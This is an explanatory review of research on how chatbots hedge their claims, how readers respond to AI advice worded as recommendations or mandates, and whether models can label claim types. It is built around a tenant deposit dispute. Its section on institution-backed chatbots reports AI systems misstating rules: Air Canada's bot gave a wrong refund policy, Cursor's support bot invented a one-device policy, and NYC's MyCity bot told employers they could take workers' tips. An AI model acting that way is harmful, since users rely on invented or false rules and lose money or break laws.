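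The 75% is probably somewhat too high by the definition of a hedge used here. The raters put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements, so an answer with "likely" counted as unhedged. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged qualifications. Still, the finding fits older evidence. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found that, in explanations of whether political statements were true, how assertive an explanation sounded to people was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty.

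### Training models to hedge

If models have usable information about their own reliability, training might teach them to express it in their prose. To try this, Tao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each of 200 questions ten times. They used the variation between its answers to rate its uncertainty on a five-level scale, then trained it on sentences that expressed the matching level. On a different set of questions, NQ-Open, the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the calibration error barely changed.

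Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separate the problem into two stages. In the first, the model learns to attach a numerical score to each sentence, and earns a reward when the scores match its consistency across repeated answers. It also has to estimate what share of its scores match. Among answers that already do well, the training gives more weight to those with a high value of

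*Z* = 1 − (estimated share − actual share)²

A model that estimates 90% when the actual share is 60% gets *Z* = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and a perfect estimate gets 1. In the second stage, another model rewrites the answer with hedges that suit each score and the audience. The extra feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the hedges to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

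Other methods also tie the choice of words to a measurement. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches the model's confidence to phrases according to how people in earlier studies understood them, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites finished answers with hedges based on a calibrated score. Software applies a fixed list of phrases more consistently than the analysts Kent tried to hold to five expressions.

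Most of these methods aim first for faithfulness, meaning the wording should match the model's own consistency. This protects the tenant when the model's answers vary between 14 and 30 days, but not when the model is consistently wrong, because a faithful model will then state the wrong deadline firmly. Partly for this reason, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues also reward accuracy and ordinary calibration during training.

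### How readers react to hedges

Hedges can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's". Whether this helps them depends on whether the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

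*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment from the same year by Kim, Liao and colleagues, compared confident answers with hedged ones. Hedging made people less confident in the system and less inclined to accept its answers. Later papers describe the effect on accuracy differently. Tao and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve people's performance. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise it as finding lower acceptance and no gain in accuracy.

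Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment helps explain how both outcomes are possible. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 chose one from 24, without the person seeing the choice. The model had picked the right piece in only 36% of the turns that the researchers used. They showed these turns to 210 people in Britain, who decided whether to accept each move. Every participant saw one of five versions:

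| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the model sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| The description plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| The description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
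| The original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. When the researchers, who knew the answers, put hedges only on mistakes, people judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board.

No real chatbot can identify in advance which of its answers are wrong. When hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, the gap in acceptance between right and wrong moves was only 10 percentage points, compared with 37 for the well-placed hedges. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which moves were wrong, since 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the sample. People still accepted right moves less often when they carried a needless hedge (49%, compared with 87% for the same moves without one), although the study did not formally test this comparison.

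The second row of the table may matter most for the tenant. Describing the chosen piece cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the model sound less sure, because it gave people something to compare with their request. Similarly, "The landlord has 30 days under the tenancy statute" gives the tenant a source to check, while "The landlord probably has 30 days" makes them doubt the figure without helping them check it. This suggests that a model should first give the source of a claim, and add hedges only if its uncertainty proves to be a reliable guide to its accuracy.

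The participants judged recordings and their decisions did not affect the game, so people with money at stake might check more carefully. But gentle wording causes problems in other settings too. In a crowdsourced study for *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of false statements after reading a model's response to them. Most forms of disagreement, including indirect disagreement and disagreement mixed with agreement, did not reliably convey that the statement was false.

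### Forecasts

Everything so far concerns questions that already have an answer. In a forecast such as "The landlord will probably pay once the letter arrives", "probably" can express either the model's doubt about a fact or the chance of an event that nobody can be sure of. US intelligence analysts confused the two when their rules left "confidence" undefined.

The difference affects measurements of confidence. Suppose that 70% of landlords in this position pay. If a model writes "the landlord will pay" in ten attempts out of ten, Liu and Cohan's method would give it an internal confidence of 100% because its answers are consistent, but the right confidence is 70%. Training a model to match its wording to its consistency could therefore make its forecasts sound far too certain.

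There seems to be no study of how often chatbots state a forecast as settled fact when free to choose their wording. Forecasting research usually fixes the answer format in advance. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), for example, requires a yes or no and a score from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("extremely likely"), which the researchers rescale to a probability and compare with human forecasts. Such scores show what a model can report on request, but not whether it would have written "will pay" or "will probably pay" when answering a tenant.

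Indirect evidence gives some reason for concern. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested seldom hedged unless asked to. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), on how models communicate risk, cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that extends to deposit disputes, models would be less likely to explain the odds to tenants with more to lose.

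Scoring a worded forecast takes one more step than scoring a percentage, because somebody has to turn the words into a number. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) averages several older studies of how people read such phrases. "Almost certain" comes out at 92%, "reasonably certain" at 80% and "not certain" at 40%, but "I'm not certain, but it could be" at 56%. Once there is a number, the standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared error used earlier for the deposit service's published forecasts (lower is better). If 70% of landlords pay, the average scores for three wordings are:

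| Forecast | Read as | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "The landlord will pay." | 100% | 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.300 |
| "The landlord will probably pay." | 75% | 0.7 × 0.25² + 0.3 × 0.75² = 0.2125 |
| "There is a 70% chance that the landlord will pay." | 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.210 |

The flat statement does worst by a wide margin, while "probably" does almost as well as the exact figure. So a chatbot that can't justify a precise percentage loses little by using an ordinary hedge, as long as the hedge is roughly right and the reader takes it as intended.

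*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises experiments in which people took the same hedge to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were serious. A tenant may therefore think the risk is higher when told "You may lose the whole deposit" than when told "You may get a late reply", even if the model uses "may" for the same odds in both. Giving a percentage avoids some of this misreading. The test with real disputes proposed earlier could show how well chatbots word their forecasts, if the researchers recorded the sentence each model wrote before asking it for a number.

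### What a perfect hedge would leave out

Suppose a developer solved all these problems, so that statements with "probably" were right 75% of the time and every reader took them that way. The chatbot then writes, "The landlord should probably return it within 30 days." The tenant would know that the sentence has a 75% chance of being right, but not whether it states a rule, a forecast or an opinion about what is fair.

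Calculating the 75% would have required choosing one of these readings before marking the sentence right or wrong. The studies of markers avoid this choice because nearly all their questions have a single factual answer.

Advice often has no correct answer to compare it with, so researchers can check only whether how confident it sounds matches how stable it is when the question is reworded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran a similar check on moral verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They gave four models 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then retold the same conflicts in other ways. Retelling a story in the third person changed 27% of the verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits. It also made the explanations slightly more confident, by about one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, per 1,200 words.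 That shift is tiny, and the models are old, but readers could not have told from the wording that the verdict depended on how someone told the story.

Marker-based methods can make the confusion between claim types worse. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* lists "must" and "might" among the words that express uncertainty, as they often do. A program that treated every "must" this way would record "You must upload your tenancy agreement" as a confident guess about the world. A rewriting model given only the sentence and a score of 75% might then soften it to "You should probably upload your tenancy agreement", which turns a requirement into advice.

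"You probably have to upload your tenancy agreement" would be better, because it separates doubt about whether the rule exists from what the rule requires. If the rule exists, uploading is mandatory, and the service will refuse to open a case for a tenant who didn't upload the agreement because they took "probably" to mean that it was only a good idea.

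## Whether readers treat AI advice as a rule

Readers can also mistake advice for a requirement, however it is worded. Suppose the dispute service's chatbot recommends writing to the landlord first, and two tenants do so. One thinks a letter will probably work. The other thinks the service won't open a case without one. A researcher who only counted letters would miss this difference, but the tenants would act differently if the landlord moved abroad and left no address. The first would skip the letter and open a dispute, while the second might spend weeks looking for an address, or give up.

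The first tenant follows the advice because it seems right, and the second because it seems binding. Most experiments on AI advice record only whether people follow it, so researchers can't distinguish between these two reasons from the results.

### The crisis hotline experiment

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of wording. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American,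 and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group decided without any AI. The other four groups also saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which differed between groups in two ways:

- **Bias.** One version of the model was much more likely to suggest the police for African-American or Muslim men, and the other was not. Training on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to create the bias.
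- **Style.** The prescriptive style was a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The descriptive style was a flag: "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the prescriptive groups saw a recommendation to send it and the descriptive groups saw no flag.

The table shows how much a suggestion to call the police changed the odds that participants did so, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A value of 1 means no effect.

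| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

If 30% of people would have called the police anyway (an invented figure), the biased model's recommendation would raise that to about 55% among clinicians and 62% among non-experts. Its flag would leave both groups at or slightly below 30%.

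The biased recommendations also led people to make different decisions depending on the man's race or religion. Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. With biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men in both groups. For Muslim men, the odds were 1.49 times as high among clinicians and 1.72 times as high among non-experts. With biased flags, there was no significant disparity. Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement.

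### What the flags leave unexplained

People may have obeyed the recommendation and only considered the flag, but a flag may also be easier to overlook. The prescriptive groups saw a recommendation for every call, while the descriptive groups saw nothing for some calls. Adam and colleagues don't report whether participants noticed the flags. Some clinicians must have, since the unbiased model's flags affected their decisions, but the non-experts showed no clear response to flags from either model.

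The two messages also differ in content. A "risk of violence" flag is a prediction about the caller, which participants had to combine with the instruction about when to call the police. The recommendation already included that step. As should be possible with a prediction, participants could believe the flag and still think the risk too small to justify sending officers.

Presenting the unbiased model's suggestions as flags also weakened their effect on non-experts, from 2.87 to 1.18. The experiment had no correct answers, only a standard of equal treatment, so it can't show which style leads to better decisions. With an accurate model, flags might have made useful advice less effective.

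The evidence that people followed a biased model's recommendations more than its flags is strong, because the confidence intervals are far apart. The evidence that flags removed racial disparity is weaker. Clinicians' odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags, but the confidence intervals for these two ratios overlap a good deal.

The experiment did not measure whether participants felt obliged to follow the model's advice. "Our model thinks you should" is phrased as an opinion, and participants were free to ignore the advice.

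### Two later trials with doctors

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers twelve simulated emergencies and limited time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants made some decisions without AI, some with a display that summarised the patient's information, and some with the same display and a recommendation.

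Participants were more likely to decide correctly when shown both the information and the recommendation than without AI, although the recommendations were sometimes wrong. Information alone brought no significant improvement. The two displays didn't differ significantly from each other, so the trial doesn't establish that the recommendation made the difference, but with only 35 people it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

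Timing may affect whether readers treat AI advice as a rule. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already made a provisional decision, so they could use it as a check. Some liked this, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

In a larger trial, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers deliberately picked complex cases, in which the AI often gave poor advice. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, and decided one case without any. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment.

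| What the physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although earlier research had suggested that less prescriptive advice would protect physicians' own reasoning. No kind of advice made a significant difference compared with having none.

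This contradicts Adam and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because all three formats were recommendations about what to do, and none was a plain description like "this patient resembles others who died after receiving fluids". The results suggest that a simple recommendation is easier to think about than a list. Several physicians who saw options to consider complained of conflicting suggestions, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid would have preferred to know what to do.

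Physicians in the trial chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw a single recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they decided alone. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, so they sometimes relied on the advice too much. But they often chose a plan close to the recommended one instead, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about drugs to raise blood pressure. They did this more when the recommendation was poor, and these adjusted plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation.

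The adjustments suggest that the physicians treated the output as advice, because people who think an instruction binds them don't usually follow only part of it. Adam and colleagues could not have seen this behaviour because their participants had only two options, whereas Sivaraman and colleagues offered 14 to 16 for each patient.

One physician's comment does hint at something closer to obligation, describing spending longer on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The physician felt pressure to justify the decision, but not necessarily to follow the AI's advice. Those two pressures might be hard to separate in a hospital that recorded every departure from the advice.

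### Trust in chatbots

Nobody appears to have used a modern chatbot to repeat the comparison between recommendations and flags. The closest experiments compare giving people advice with giving them none.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. The chatbots stated and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers did. Participants rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People can evidently find a chatbot convincing without doing what it recommends, at least when the decision depends mainly on their own values.

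People defer more on questions of fact. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for being right. They didn't have to use the advice, and being paid for accuracy gave them a reason to follow it only if they believed it, so they seem to have misplaced their trust rather than obeyed. If tenants resemble these participants, the 30-day sentence is riskier than the advice to write a letter, because it looks like a fact rather than a choice.

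### How binding "must", "should" and "may" sound

Medicine has the best evidence on how readers understand words of obligation, because doctors have to act on guidelines that other people wrote. In one survey, 445 people who had registered for a US conference on healthcare research in 2008 read recommendations containing twelve such terms. They moved a slider from 0 ("no obligation") to 100 ("full obligation") to show how much obligation they thought the authors intended:

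- "Must" had a median of 100, and the middle half of the answers covered only 5 points.
- "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33.
- All the other terms fell in between, with wide and overlapping ranges.

Readers therefore agree about "must" and broadly agree that "may" is weak, but they disagree about the strength of the words in between. More than half of these respondents had helped to write guidelines, so inexperience can't fully explain the disagreement. Similarly, 136 developers of German-language guidelines who were surveyed rated the equivalents of "must" and "must not" as highly binding but disagreed about those of "shall" and "should". Two of the five negative phrasings also seemed more binding than their positive counterparts, so "you should not delay" may put more pressure on a tenant than "you should act soon".

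Guidelines make it harder for readers to tell how binding a recommendation is by relying on "should", the word with the least settled meaning. *Wording of American Urological Association Guideline Recommendations* examined 754 recommendations and found that their wording did not signal their strength. The association grades its recommendations from conditional to strong, but "should" was by far the most common modal verb, at 73.9%.

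Some authors add a qualifier instead. According to *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation*, a review of antimicrobial guidelines for British vets, phrases such as "ideally" and "whenever possible" emphasise that the recommendations are voluntary. But they do this by making the advice vaguer, because a vet has to decide what counts as possible.

*Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues, 2012) reports that Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague or nonspecific ones 35% of the time. "Vague" here means that the recommendation leaves the action undefined, as in "if clinically appropriate", and has little to do with how binding the wording is. Doctors may ignore a vague recommendation because they can't tell what following it would involve. The two rates also come from different recommendations, and the clear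 ones may have asked for easier things.

Woolf and colleagues also pass on the rule that guideline authors should not use assertions of fact as recommendations. Their example is a guideline which states that chromones, a type of allergy drug, are effective against hay fever. That statement is a description, and it leaves open whether doctors should prescribe chromones when other drugs may work better. The hotline experiment favoured descriptions, but it had a different aim. Guideline authors want doctors to act on advice that a panel has checked, while Adam and colleagues wanted people to resist advice from a biased model. A developer choosing a style for a chatbot therefore has to judge how often its advice is right.

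### When advice starts to bind

Some doctors complain that guidelines have become too binding. Cappato, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society*, write that recommendations have escalated "to a level close to imperative statements". In their view, doctors now treat them as "persuasive obligations" even when the underlying studies are weak, and courts use them to settle disputes about treatment. They argue that courts should stop, because guidelines are meant to assist doctors' decisions, not impose them.

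This is the opinion of a group of heart specialists, not a survey result. It also conflicts with the Dutch figures, because doctors who felt bound by clear recommendations would presumably follow them more than two thirds of the time. But it does describe one way advice can become a rule without any change of wording. If a court will judge a doctor against a guideline, ignoring it carries a penalty, so the doctor is right to treat it as an obligation.

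The same could happen to a chatbot's advice. Suppose the dispute service's adjudicators started to look unfavourably on tenants who had not written to the landlord first. The advice "It is worth writing to the landlord" would then work much like a requirement, and labelling it a "recommendation" would mislead the tenant about the consequences of ignoring it.

### Why people comply with "should"

Only one of these experiments both varied the wording and asked people how they interpreted it. In *Language matters*, Kuang and Bicchieri (2024) gave 1,450 people ten tokens each and let them decide how many to donate to charity. Before deciding, most saw a message that encouraged them to give all ten. Afterwards, the researchers asked them what the message had meant and sorted the answers into categories.

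| Message | Gave all ten tokens | Common readings of the message |
|---|---|---|
| "Donate all 10 tokens to the charity" | 35% | A rule or part of the instructions (61.4%) |
| "People should donate all 10 tokens" | 29% | Feeling coerced (30.8%); following a rule (20.9%) |
| "It is desirable" to donate them | 22% | Socially encouraged (50.5%) |
| "Most people think one should" donate them | 12% | – |

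The reported odds ratios imply that only about 5% of people who saw no message gave everything.

"Most people think one should donate" is a description of other people's opinions. It contains the same "should", but fewer than half as many people complied as with the direct version. Messages of this kind struck 19.6% of readers as vague or uninformative, compared with 6.9% for the direct ones. Readers wondered who these people were, how many of them there were and whether they really donated. A chatbot that writes "most advisers think tenants should write first" would invite the same doubts, although it gives the tenant more to question than "you should write first". (The experiment didn't test statements about what people actually do, such as "most people donate", which may work differently.)

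In the written answers, some of the roughly 91 people in the "should" group took the message as a rule and complied, but more saw it as an attempt to force them and resisted. Advice that seems binding can therefore be less effective than advice that seems right. Among readers told that donating everything was "permissible", 83.3% mentioned their own freedom to choose.

These results may not carry over to chatbots, because the messages came from the researchers who ran the game, and participants could reasonably think that the researchers set its rules. Participants also explained their choices after making them, so some of the reasons may be excuses. The wording made little difference in a second experiment, where participants had received 30 tokens because a stranger trusted them, and the message encouraged them to return half. Kuang and Bicchieri suggest that when a norm is already strong,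 people have little reason to look for other readings of the message. A tenant in a first dispute probably has no firm idea of what is normal, so may depend on the wording more than an experienced landlord would.

The hotline experiment and the two trials with doctors measured choices, which could reflect either kind of following. The surveys of "must" and "should" measured how binding the words seem, but not how people acted on them. Kuang and Bicchieri come closest to measuring both, but they used messages written by people.

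A test with a chatbot could build on the two tenants. Researchers would give everyone the same advice to write to the landlord first, phrased as "it is worth", "you should" or "you must", and then reveal that the landlord has left no address. People who had followed the advice because it seemed right should drop it, while those who had thought it binding should keep searching for an address or ask for an exemption. A simpler check would be to ask "What would happen if you ignored this?" and see whether people imagine a worse outcome or a penalty.

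### When a chatbot speaks for an institution

Readers have better reasons to treat a statement as binding when the chatbot belongs to an organisation that makes rules. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that direct studies of such chatbots are rare. They reviewed 18 related experiments according to whether people doubted, checked or relied on an answer, but not whether they felt bound by it. The best evidence on whether people feel bound comes from cases that went wrong.

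In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the policy on another page of the airline's website did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible.

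The chatbot's answer described a rule incorrectly, and the passenger took the answer for the rule itself. The British Columbia tribunal treated the answer as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone relied on. It did not find that the chatbot had created a new refund policy. In Austin's terms, the chatbot had the authority to report the airline's rules but not to make them. The passenger still received compensation because the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answer.

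In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, asked its support bot why they kept getting logged out. The bot replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The company had no such policy, and one of its founders apologised after some customers said they were cancelling. The customers had asked for a description of a fault, and the bot had answered with an invented mandate. They had little reason to doubt it, because a company might well announce a new rule through its support service.

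New York City's MyCity chatbot made the reverse mistake and told users they could do things that a legal mandate forbade. The city launched it in 2023 to help businesses deal with local government. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, journalists found it telling business owners that they could take their workers' tips and advising landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who receive federal housing assistance. An employer who trusted the chatbot could break the law while believing that the city had approved.

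The city knew of the general danger. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that an official responsible for the chatbot had mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government". The chatbot stayed online after the journalists published their findings, until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, needed to cut spending. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and used its cost of about $500,000 as an example of waste. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had not yet set a date for removing it, while VICE describes it as already discontinued.

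Government guidance can mislead even when nothing in it is made up. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied automated legal guidance such as the Interactive Tax Assistant, the US tax agency's online question-and-answer tool. They argue that such tools present complicated or unsettled law as if it were simple. The agency's answer is a simplified description of the law, but it passes for the law itself. The user may feel bound by the answer, but it generally doesn't bind the agency, so a taxpayer who follows it and turns out to owe more can't rely on it as the airline passenger relied on the chatbot.

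In each of these cases, a system misreported or oversimplified a rule, and its users had sensible reasons to believe it. Nobody mistook advice for a requirement. Labelling the type of claim would have helped them little, because the label "mandate" would have fit Cursor's invented policy as well as a real one. The users needed to know who had made the rule and where to read it. A link to the fare conditions would have let the airline passenger find the mistake, and a link to the labour law would have done the same for an employer in New York.

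Chatbots seldom link to their sources. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and three other assistants. Among answers that contained something checkable and received a relevant reply, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers. The saved conversations may be missing some sources that users could see at the time, and they don't show whether anyone checked elsewhere. Still, a tenant who reads "According to the tenancy statute, the landlord has 30 days" will often have to find the statute without help.

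## Whether labels can be applied correctly and help readers

Labels are useful only if they are applied correctly and help readers make better decisions. A service that answers thousands of tenants a day can't pay housing advisers to label every sentence, so a language model would have to do it. If the model labelled "It is worth writing to the landlord" a mandate, the tenant would be worse off than with no label. There is a fair amount of evidence about whether models can apply labels correctly, but very little about whether labels improve readers' decisions.

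### Models that go by the word "must"

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models can recognise an obligation. They took about 440 everyday sentences that place no duty on anyone, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and wrote second versions containing "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They then asked each model whether each sentence was "deontic". These are the shares that the models counted as deontic:

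| Model | Original sentence | With an obligation word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% |

On average, the models classified 79% of the everyday sentences with "should" as deontic, close to the 86% for those with "must". A labeller that worked this way would mark most advice as mandatory. However, the models could answer only yes or no, so they could not label a sentence as advice.

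People also respond to words like "must", but less strongly than GPT-4o does. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how strongly sentences implied an obligation. Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 5, but the people's answers started at 1. Allowing for this, "must" raised people's ratings by about 36% of their scale and GPT-4o's by 96%.

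Some of GPT-4o's answers were arguably not mistakes. One test sentence was "I ought to put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake." A linguist would call this "ought" deontic because it is about what the speaker should do, but Park and colleagues wanted models to answer yes only when there was a real obligation. When they asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, even those with "must". Other models still relied on the keyword. So for some models, much of the problem goes away when the question defines what counts as an obligation, just as GRADE and the internet standards define their verbs.

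The remedy that Park and colleagues propose also works by making the definition clearer. They put four labelled examples in the prompt and told the model to explain its reasoning. One example, "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory", counts as an obligation. Another, "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!", does not. These are the average shares of everyday sentences with an obligation word that six models called obligations:

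| Prompt | Average of six models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 88% | 62% |
| Two examples | 48% | 8% |
| Four examples | 41% | 6% |
| Four examples and an instruction to reason | 28% | 8% |

GPT-4o started at 62% here rather than 98%, so the size of the error evidently depends on the set-up. The models still correctly identified about 95% of the sentences that did describe duties. But those sentences also contained an obligation word, so the test doesn't show whether the models would detect a mandate without one, such as "Upload your tenancy agreement before Friday".

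All the models in the study date from 2024, so the 98% is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. A developer could easily repeat the test on a current model. The test would be more informative if it offered four possible answers instead of two and included mandates that contain no modal verb.

Models also judged 110 scenarios in which something prevented a person from meeting an obligation, as when a family emergency called a volunteer away from a promised shift at a food bank. Adding "must" made little difference to whether the models thought the person still had to comply. Perhaps the keyword misleads models mainly when they classify a sentence in isolation. If so, a labelling prompt might work better by asking what happens to someone who ignores the sentence instead of what type of sentence it is.

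### Drawing conclusions from rules

A labeller also has to understand what follows from a rule. For example, if the service doesn't require a letter, the tenant may skip it, but this doesn't mean letters are forbidden. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 640 short inferences about obligation and permission, and on 480 about what is certain or possible.

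Without examples in the prompt, all five models did worse on inferences about obligation than on inferences about certainty. GPT-4o got 84% of the obligation inferences right and 94% of the certainty ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the obligation set included some patterns that logicians dispute. For instance, in standard logic "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", which most people would reject. With one worked example of each pattern, GPT-4o's score on obligations rose to 97%. Asking the models to reason step by step helped little on these problems and sometimes made their answers worse.

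Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, and the answer key wrong. The models often failed to infer that an action is permitted from the fact that it is required. In one case, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health" because a requirement leaves no choice. The benchmark counts this as wrong because it uses "can choose to" to express permission. But GPT-4o's reading seems right, and a labeller needs it to distinguish a recommendation, which readers are free to reject, from a mandate.

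The effect of content is more worrying. GPT-4o got 94% of the obligation problems right when the statements agreed with common sense, but only 72% when they didn't, as with "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Four of the five models did better on statements that agreed with common sense. A labeller with this weakness might mislabel the rules that tenants most need to know about. If a service refused phone photographs of damage, for example, the model might label that rule as advice because it is so unusual.

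### How far people agree

We can't expect a model to apply labels consistently if trained people can't. Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label 80% of the sentences in a set of chatbot answers as descriptions and the rest as advice, and they give the same label to 90% of the sentences. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. A kappa of about 0.7 can mean that they disagree on one sentence in ten.

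Annotators for *FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2026) marked factual claims, and any sources cited for them, in 3,226 sentences from news articles. Value judgements and commands count as non-factual, so "They shouldn't have had anything to do with this investigation" gets no tag. On the sample that both annotators marked, only about 1,700 words, overall agreement (kappa) was 0.82. It was 0.88 for identifying sources but 0.70 for factual claims that cite one.

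Mor-Lan and colleagues single out as hard the distinction between sentences that quote somebody as evidence for a fact and sentences that simply report what the person said. They put "Mr Musk said: 'One day Starship will land on the rusty sands of Mars'" in the second group and tag the whole sentence as a fact without a source. Musk's statement is a prediction, but the scheme has no tag for predictions and no separate tags for recommendations and mandates. Annotators who had to separate all four claim types would probably agree less often.

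The closest match to a claim-type scheme comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Notes2Skills*. Their system turns scientists' laboratory notes into instructions for an AI agent that processes the data. Annotators first decided whether a passage contained a directive, meaning anything that should affect how the agent handles the data. They then gave each directive one of three labels:

- **FACT:** the author states it without hedging ("this part is invalid, truncate it").
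- **JUDGMENT:** the author is unsure ("I am not sure the second read is reliable").
- **SUGGESTION:** the author offers an optional step ("try a fresh buffer next time").

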